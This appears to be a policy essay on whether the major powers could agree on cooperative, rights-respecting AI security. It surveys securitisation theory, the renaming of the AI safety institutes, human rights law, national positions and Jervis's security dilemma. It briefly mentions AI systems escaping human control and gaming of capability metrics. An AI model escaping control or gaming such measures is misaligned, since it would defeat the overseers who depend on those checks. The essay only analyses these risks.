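# Could the major powers agree on AI security that is cooperative and respects human rights?

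## What would cooperative and rights-respecting AI security be, and what counts as feasible?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is cooperation between rivals, but its implications for human rights are unclear because neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

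AI security, broadly defined, is the protection of states and people from harm by AI. The harm can come from military use, misuse by criminals or terrorists, theft of a model, or loss of human control over one. Governments can pursue AI security by racing to stay ahead of their rivals, by bargaining with them, or by bargaining with them under rules that also protect people's rights. The third approach is the most demanding, and its political feasibility depends mainly on the United States and China, then on Russia, and on the European Union, which matters here more as a rule-maker than as a military power.

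Much of the bargaining concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They are a type of foundation model, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as a model trained on large amounts of data for use in a range of tasks. Developers train and run them using computing power, or compute, from specialised chips in data centres. Governments are interested in compute because they can count chips and block their sale, whereas a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy was the H200 from the American company Nvidia, and only under licence. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

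### The senses of AI security

Engineers often use "AI security" more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems themselves against theft, tampering and hidden backdoors. Defence officials tend to mean protecting the country from enemies who use AI. People who worry about loss of control usually say "AI safety". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that in English, "safety" concerns harm in general, while "security" suggests an attacker. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both. When Xi called in Shenzhen for China and the United States to guard against the "safety risks" of AI, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the word "safety" was a translator's choice.

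The difference may be more than a matter of translation. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined laws, executive orders and strategies from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. They measured how often terms appear within 15 words of each other, on a scale where 0 means as often as chance would produce and 1 means always together. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name: the EU a product to certify, the United States a system to optimise, and China social infrastructure to keep in order. If so, a joint promise of "AI safety" could commit its signatories to quite different things.

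Their numbers support a weaker claim better than the strong one. The Chinese association with "stability" is loose, and only slightly stronger than those with "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). A word that covers the meanings of two English words will also be associated with a wider mix of terms. The American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so part of the American evidence is out of date. Negotiators still need to name the harm they want to prevent, because the word "safety" does not specify it.

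### What changes when AI becomes a security matter

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how issues come to be treated as matters of security, a process they called securitisation. An official presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a state, an economy or a way of life. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors in which they looked for securitisation: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Once an issue is securitised, ministers and intelligence agencies take over decisions that parliaments, regulators or courts would otherwise share, and secrecy, surveillance and trade bans become easier to defend. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking of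 any claim that something is a security threat: "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?"

The British and American AI safety institutes, small government bodies that test advanced models, went through a mild version of this in 2025. On 14 February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government paper, announced a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", both of which are questions of rights. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had worked on security from the start. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI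 industry, saw a turn towards the defence and national security apparatus. Both accounts could be true, since the same staff could go on running the same tests while a complaint about a discriminatory model no longer had an obvious place to go. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the tasks he gave the centre were mostly about national security. It was to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess adversaries' AI systems, and help secure "U.S. dominance of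 international AI standards". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) read the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

The change in who decides came later. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later the Associated Press wrote that CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, in a story PBS News ran as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

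Neither institute fits the theory perfectly. Nobody claimed emergency powers, and the American motive was at least as commercial as defensive. When the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, it chose "measurement, evaluation and science" rather than "security", as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records. But rights questions did fall outside the British institute's security remit, and the American institute's findings disappeared from public view.

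Scholars and diplomats disagree about whether treating AI as a security threat helps cooperation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article, concludes that governments cooperate better and for longer when they treat AI as a risk to manage than when they look for a threat. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, takes nearly the opposite view in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), arguing that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. The effect depends largely on what governments want security from. If the danger is the other country's AI, racing is the natural response, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But a terrorist with an engineered virus, or a model that nobody can switch off, is a danger to both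 governments.

### Security with a rival

The idea that enemies can be safe only together comes from the Cold War. In 1982 an independent commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme published *Common Security*. The commission's members included Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs. *Common Security* argued that because neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, each depended on the other's restraint to survive, and any bid for superiority would only frighten the other side into matching it. Each government therefore had an interest in its enemy feeling reasonably secure. A decade later American strategists, including the future defence secretaries William Perry and Ashton Carter, developed a related programme called cooperative security, in which states would seek safety through agreed restraint and openness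 with rivals rather than superiority over them.

Applying this to AI requires the extra assumption that governments don't think they can make themselves safe by getting ahead. In 1982 both sides knew that they could not win a nuclear war. But a government with a lead in AI may believe that the lead makes it safe, and Bessent's remark suggests that some in Washington do.

A second difficulty is that common security, in its original form, does not protect human rights. The Palme Commission advised governments to keep arms negotiations separate from their other political disputes, which would include disputes over censorship or political prisoners. This arguably excludes rights from negotiations. Greminger's article has a similar gap. It endorses a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk built from shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and collective responses, but that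 outline does not include human rights.

### The human rights test

Respect for rights therefore needs its own test, and international law already has one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, is the main global treaty on civil liberties. Where it lets a state limit a right, the bodies that interpret it ask about three things:

- **Legality.** Does a clear, public law authorise the interference?
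- **Necessity.** Does the measure serve a legitimate aim, such as national security, that a gentler measure would not achieve?
- **Proportionality.** Is the harm to the people affected in proportion to the gain?

People affected by a security measure must also be able to challenge it before a court or another independent body. A treaty rule that made data centres report customers who rent very large amounts of compute could well meet these requirements if it had a proper law behind it, since it would affect only a small number of big customers. A duty to scan every chatbot conversation for signs of weapons-making would affect millions of people with no connection to weapons, and would almost certainly be disproportionate.

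AI security affects at least four of the covenant's rights. Monitoring users affects privacy, and rules about what a model may say affect expression. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, affect the right to life. The right to a fair trial is at stake when a prosecutor relies on a model's output that the defence cannot examine. The three-part test suits privacy and expression best, because the covenant forbids arbitrary killing outright and no security gain excuses a trial that lacks basic fairness. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some rights, but never the right to life. These emergency powers are a legal form of the exceptional politics that Buzan and Wæver described, and the law limits them.

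The Soviet Union ratified the covenant in 1973, and Russia remains bound by it. The United States ratified it in 1992, with reservations and a declaration that its main articles do not by themselves create rules that American courts can apply. All 27 EU member states are parties, but the EU itself is not, because only states can join. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified. Ratification is a poor guide to conduct. Russia even accepts individual complaints to the covenant's supervisory committee, which the United States does not. But without Chinese ratification, the United States and China could not rely on the covenant as law that binds them both, so they would have to write any protections they wanted into their own agreement.

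### Cooperation and rights as separate tests

An agreement can pass one test and fail the other. Four real measures, not all of them about AI, fill the possible combinations.

| | Respects rights | Fails to, or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative with rivals** | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) |
| **Not cooperative with rivals** | EU AI Act (2024) | China's Generative AI Measures (2023) |

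The United States, China and the EU all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The declaration lists the protection of human rights among the issues that governments need to address. It is an undemanding example of cooperative, rights-respecting AI security because it places no limits on anyone.

Greminger cites the UN Convention against Cybercrime as proof that countries can still agree despite their divisions. Russia had pressed for such a treaty for years, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. Human rights organisations objected that it lets police seek electronic evidence across borders for any crime punishable by four or more years in prison, and leaves most of the safeguards to each country's own law. The convention contains human rights clauses, and a government that trusts them would place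 the convention one cell further left in the table.

The EU passed its AI Act without negotiating a deal with any rival. The act, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, aims to protect "fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and environmental sustainability". It bans uses such as social scoring but exempts national security. China's measures on generative AI are also unilateral. They restrict chatbots from producing "fake and harmful information", including content about the "subversion of state power", and the Carnegie Endowment judged that their main purpose was to control information. The grid sorts measures rather than countries, so China appears in both rows.

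### Feasibility and levels of commitment

Many designs for AI treaties would work if governments wanted them. To be politically feasible, an agreement must also pass three tests.

Governments with the authority to bind their countries must agree. A leader's signature may not be enough. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles with Leonid Brezhnev in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. The agreement must then survive a quarrel or a change of leader. Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its side. Most importantly, the parties must comply. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

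How hard these tests are depends on how much an agreement asks. Commitments come in five levels, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. **Talks.** Officials meet and explain themselves. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China suspended the talks the following July over US arms sales to Taiwan.
2. **Joint statements.** Governments declare a shared principle. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".
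3. **Confidence-building measures.** These lower the risk of misjudgement without limiting what a state may have. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.
4. **Binding rules without inspection.** States accept a legal limit and take each other's word for it, as they did in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.
5. **Verified limits.** States accept a legal limit and let others check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed.

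A joint statement is easy to reach and keep, mostly because it forbids so little. Verified limits are the hardest to negotiate, but only they give a government an agreed way to check whether its rival is cheating. The Carnegie Endowment expected AI diplomacy to begin with nonbinding declarations and norms, and thought formal treaties impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

News reports use the word "agreement" for all five levels, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a government has given something up. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) used it for what the three presidents announced on energy and nuclear risks, and Bessent's listeners heard it used for military AI that same week.

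## What does each major power want, and what will its domestic politics allow?

The four powers name many of the same dangers in their official documents. They disagree more about who should write the rules and whether those rules should protect rights.

### The United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the main statement of American policy. It opens with Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, and the three officials who signed it compare AI to the space race.

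The dangers the plan names include cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, theft of American models, and hidden backdoors in Chinese ones. The White House proposed tests and research for most of these. It was firmest about biology, where it proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises.

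Concern about hacking grew in the spring of 2026 after the American company Anthropic announced a powerful new model called Mythos, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order creates no compulsory licence, so developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.

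Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Earlier that year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company that repeatedly refuses such uses now risks losing its government contracts.

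The Trump administration offers friendly countries substantial cooperation but opposes global rules. It wants to sell them complete packages of American chips, models and software, and it leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a Pax Silica summit in June 2026 that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

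The United States objects mostly to binding rules and new institutions. It endorsed the Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggested that Washington might be open to that kind of cooperation.

Washington also deals with Beijing directly. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In May Bessent had said the purpose of talks was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this focus as a way to discuss a shared enemy without discussing limits on either state. Bessent also said that China was interested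 in guardrails because the United States was ahead, which gives the administration another reason to protect its lead.

When American officials talk about rights and AI, they mostly mean free speech. The Action Plan told a standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for tests of Chinese models for censorship and criticised Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards on facial recognition. These are real rights issues, but the plan mostly criticises Beijing or the previous administration. Its safeguard against government interference with speech barely covers surveillance by American agencies.

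### China

Most of the thirteen points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, concern development: data centres, open-source software, and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, a system for testing models, ways to trace misuse, and the sharing of information about threats. The plan makes the United Nations "the main channel" for AI governance and calls for respect for national sovereignty. None of the points deals with military AI.

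Xi has since put more weight on loss of control. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that countries should set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (DW). *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026) reports that in the same speech he urged governments to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security. Chinese officials often use that phrase about American export controls. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

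China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will be based. It aims to promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. The United States is not a member. So far, the stated aims do not commit anyone to limit AI models or admit inspectors.

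China's plan never uses the words "human rights", although it calls for protecting privacy, removing bias, and safeguarding the rights and interests of women and children. Chinese officials do not reject human rights, but their official doctrine puts the rights to subsistence and development first, on the grounds that people who lack food, medicine or schooling can do little with their other rights. Under this doctrine, each country should then advance the other rights at a pace that suits its history and conditions. Sovereignty protects that process from foreign powers, so criticism from abroad counts as interference. By the same doctrine, access to AI is a matter of justice, and a ban on selling chips to a developing country harms the people who live there.

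Parts of this doctrine have a sound legal basis. China ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 2001, while the United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. But in 1993 China joined the consensus on the Vienna Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of development does not justify curtailing internationally recognised rights. The ranking also does little for people the state watches or censors, because they need a court that can rule against the government and the doctrine does not require one.

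### The European Union

The EU has written its concern for rights into law. Besides its bans, the AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a visa. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also assess "systemic" risks. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three are similar to risks that worry the American and Chinese governments.

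European officials support international cooperation more readily than American officials do. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had joined Pax Silica a few weeks earlier, so it is working with the UN on science and with Washington on supply chains.

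The EU's commitment to rights has limits. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues record. The act exempts national security because the EU treaties leave it to member states, and a common position on foreign or defence policy normally needs all 27 governments to agree. The EU could therefore join an agreement on how companies test and sell models, but not promise how the French army will use them.

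EU law also limits which agreements the EU can sign. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it were incompatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. An AI agreement that required European companies to hand over user records could face the same objection. These limits make the EU slower to negotiate with, but they also give its promises on rights a legal force that a presidential statement lacks.

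### Russia

Russia wants AI of its own and few rules on how its armed forces use it. In Moscow in November 2025, Vladimir Putin said Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI systems, and described language models as a matter of sovereignty because they influence what people believe. Russian diplomats argue that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons, which 166 states supported. A year later, the United States voted with Russia on the next such resolution.

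Russia is fighting a war in Ukraine in which both sides depend heavily on drones, and sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips. Limits on frontier models would affect Russia little, since it builds none of the leading ones, but limits on autonomous weapons could directly affect the war. The United States and China could therefore probably agree on frontier models without Russia, but a general agreement on military AI would have a serious gap if it left out Russia, one of the two largest nuclear powers.

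Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, includes the protection of human rights and freedoms among its principles. Yet in 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a political protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, and the Russian government no longer carries out the court's judgments.

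### Does any power have everything that a rights-respecting agreement needs?

Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that none does. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, he says that AI regulation serves human rights only if three conditions hold together:

- **Governance reach** is the practical ability to make rules and enforce them on the main developers and users of AI.
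- **Technological power** means having a large share of frontier models, chips and data under one's jurisdiction.
- **Rights commitment** is a dedication to rights that holds even when it is inconvenient for the state or the market.

In Risse's account, China has the technology and regulates it effectively but lacks a commitment to human rights, so its regulation makes repression more effective. The United States has the technology but leaves most protection to companies and a patchwork of laws. The EU is the most committed to rights but has to regulate systems that others build. Risse calls this a trilemma, though he concedes that it is not a strict one, since a government could in principle combine the technology, effective regulation and a commitment to rights. No power currently does, he argues, and countries outside the three blocs have to choose among incomplete models.

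The figures on computing power mostly support him. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, which leaves 10% for everyone else. But Europe controls something that both superpowers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, though the Dutch government, rather than Brussels, decides on the export licences.

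Risse's account of the United States needs more adjustment. His criticism of weak governance was fair when he made it, contrasting Biden's reporting rules with Trump's repeal of them. Since then the government has begun classified testing of models and has told agencies to punish contractors that restrict its use of AI. Bessent said in May 2026 that officials were consulting Google and OpenAI about when to release their next models. The government can influence AI companies, and it has chosen to do so for security. A future administration could use the same influence to protect rights, so the United States lacks the political will to do this more than the capacity.

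The European case has also weakened a little, because a 16-month delay shows that rights duties can give way to economic worries. Risse wrongly writes that all three jurisdictions have ratified the international human rights framework. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the EU cannot join it.

The three conditions matter somewhat differently for an agreement between powers than for domestic law, because the parties could combine what each has. Washington and Beijing would supply control over the technology, and the EU would supply experience of enforceable rights. But Washington and Beijing, whose consent matters most, have the least reason to invite the EU. Risse favours a global moratorium on frontier AI but admits that it is only a wish without a theory of how to get one. His more modest proposals include compulsory reporting of serious AI failures,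 as airlines report accidents, and bans on exporting AI for mass surveillance and on weapons that can kill without a human decision.

### Do Washington and Beijing see the same problem?

Jeffrey Ding, who studies AI competition between the United States and China at George Washington University, told the New York Times that cooperating on a strategic technology is already hard, and is harder when the two sides lack a clear shared view of the problem. American scholars have generally wanted to discuss extreme dangers such as AI-designed pathogens. Chinese researchers and officials have more often raised social stability and state security, including chatbots whose answers challenge China's internet controls. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to talk about misuse and the Chinese wanted to talk about export controls.

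Even specialists who meet regularly have this difficulty. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote a joint glossary but could not agree on what "loss of control" of an AI system means.

Since then the gap has narrowed, at least among experts. In May 2026, aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quoted several Chinese scholars who used terms an American specialist would recognise. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's intelligence ministry, cited Mythos and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological or financial crises. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua listed terrorists' access to cyber and biological weapons, and the danger that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. None of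 them spoke for the government, but Xi's own references to human control suggest similar concerns.

But the shared list is narrow, and safety is not the first priority for most governments. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In September 2026 ministers from the G20 countries, including China, and from the EU joined the United States in a statement favouring innovation, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

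Ding thinks the two governments can cooperate without a comprehensive treaty, and that it would be enough for their leaders to signal that cooperation is politically acceptable. Xiao also calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers cooperation in specific areas where the risks are plainly shared. Their advice fits the evidence on differing priorities, because two governments can agree to warn each other about an escaped model even if they disagree about censorship.

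### What American politics would allow

An American president has two main ways to make an international agreement. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010 by 71 votes to 26. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor can usually drop it.

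In principle, a treaty lasts longer than an executive agreement, but the difference is smaller than it looks. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Both treaties required six months' notice. An executive agreement with a notice period could give much the same warning, if the next president respected it.

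A president also needs legal authority to keep the promise. A 1961 law bars a president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, so a binding cap on autonomous weapons would probably need one or the other. Frontier models are built by private companies. Trump could promise Xi that no American company would train a model above a certain size, but he would need a statute to hold the companies to it, and in his own executive order he disclaimed any power to license models.

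Congress may pass such a statute. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Another Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

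| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act matters most for diplomacy. If the American government had evaluators inside AI laboratories, it could tell Beijing what American companies were doing, and if it could also slow those companies down, it could offer to do so in exchange for Chinese concessions. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The Act has one Republican backer, and a treaty would need many more.

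Politicians who favour cooperation with China also take a risk. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together for a public forum in Washington, Bessent wrote that Sanders should not invite "foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent was soon negotiating with Beijing about AI, which suggests that he objected more to who was talking than to the talks. Trump, as a Republican with a reputation for toughness on China, may be freer to make a deal than a Democrat would be.

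### What the companies want

According to Risse, lobbying by technology companies has blocked federal laws on privacy and platform accountability in the United States for more than two decades. In the 2026 campaign, the fund Leading the Future backed candidates friendly to the industry. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Transformer's assessment, the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favouring safety rules did well.

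On 30 November 2026, however, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

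They suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He argued that the score is easy to game and leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A company could train a model to act more skilfully without making it much better at predicting text. Two American companies that want a limit cannot yet agree on how to measure it, so Washington and Beijing will have at least as much trouble.

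The companies' support still helps diplomats. It weakens the argument that any limit would destroy the industry, and it gives legislators technical proposals to work with. But a limit on American laboratories alone would let Chinese ones catch up, and extending it to Chinese laboratories would need Beijing's approval. A company can also favour restraint at home while favouring pressure abroad. Anthropic, for example, has called for tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips.

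### Would American voters accept a deal?

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety. Gallup asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup did not mention China or a treaty in the question, and people who support rules in general may oppose them if a rival might cheat.

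American attitudes to China have softened. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs regularly asks whether the United States should "undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China" or "actively work to limit the growth of China's power". In July 2025, 53% of about 2,100 adults chose cooperation, up from 40% a year earlier. The question does not mention AI. Together the two surveys make it unlikely that the public would reject an AI agreement with China out of hand, but they don't show how well support would hold up once opponents called the agreement a gift to Beijing.

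### Who decides in Beijing

Xi Jinping leads China's Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so China cannot join an agreement on military AI without his approval. Several ministries handle civilian AI, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates chatbot output. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but it does not act against the party leadership, so it is not an independent check like the US Senate. It approved the World AI Cooperation Organization within four months of the signing, but it has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998.

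This makes a Chinese promise easy to ratify once Xi wants it. It also leaves the promise dependent on him, and makes it hard for foreigners to see which officials object or why. The objections that do surface come mostly from experts. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports talks with the Americans, told the New York Times that many Chinese scholars, especially in security and defence, see discussions of AI safety as a trap to slow China down. As evidence, they point out that Trump has loosened the rules at home. Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, argues that China would share methods for testing models and reports of accidents if the exchange were mutual, but would not submit to reviews that the United States had designed alone.

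## Why do rivals find it hard to limit a technology that gives them power?

Some Chinese scholars see AI safety talks as a trap, and American officials call their country's lead its best defence. Both are reacting to a problem much older than AI, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis described this security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

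Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British correctly saw it as a weapon aimed at them, but overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

Jervis used two games to explain why such rivals sometimes cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, hunters will catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but anyone who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Every hunter prefers the stag, so they only need confidence in one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so confidence is not enough. Both will cheat if they play only once, but cooperation becomes possible if they expect to keep playing indefinitely, because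 a player who cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these games the United States and China are playing.

The fear of being cheated matters most. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. People who believe a Chinese lead in AI would be irreversible reason like the supporters. They need not think Beijing is aggressive now, since no government can bind its successors.

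### Offence, defence and AI

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory or to protect one's own. The other is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
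|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Arms look different** | Aggression is possible, but preparations for it give warning | Doubly stable |

AI is hard to place on the first variable because it affects so many kinds of conflict. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in or a defender repair the flaw. The defender has to repair every important system, because the attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed, so a lot depends on who gets the model first and how quickly people install updates. Biology looks worse for defenders, because releasing a pathogen could take much less time than vaccinating a population. And if AI speeds up research on AI, a small lead could grow, which would reward moving early, much as an advantage for the offence rewards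 striking first.

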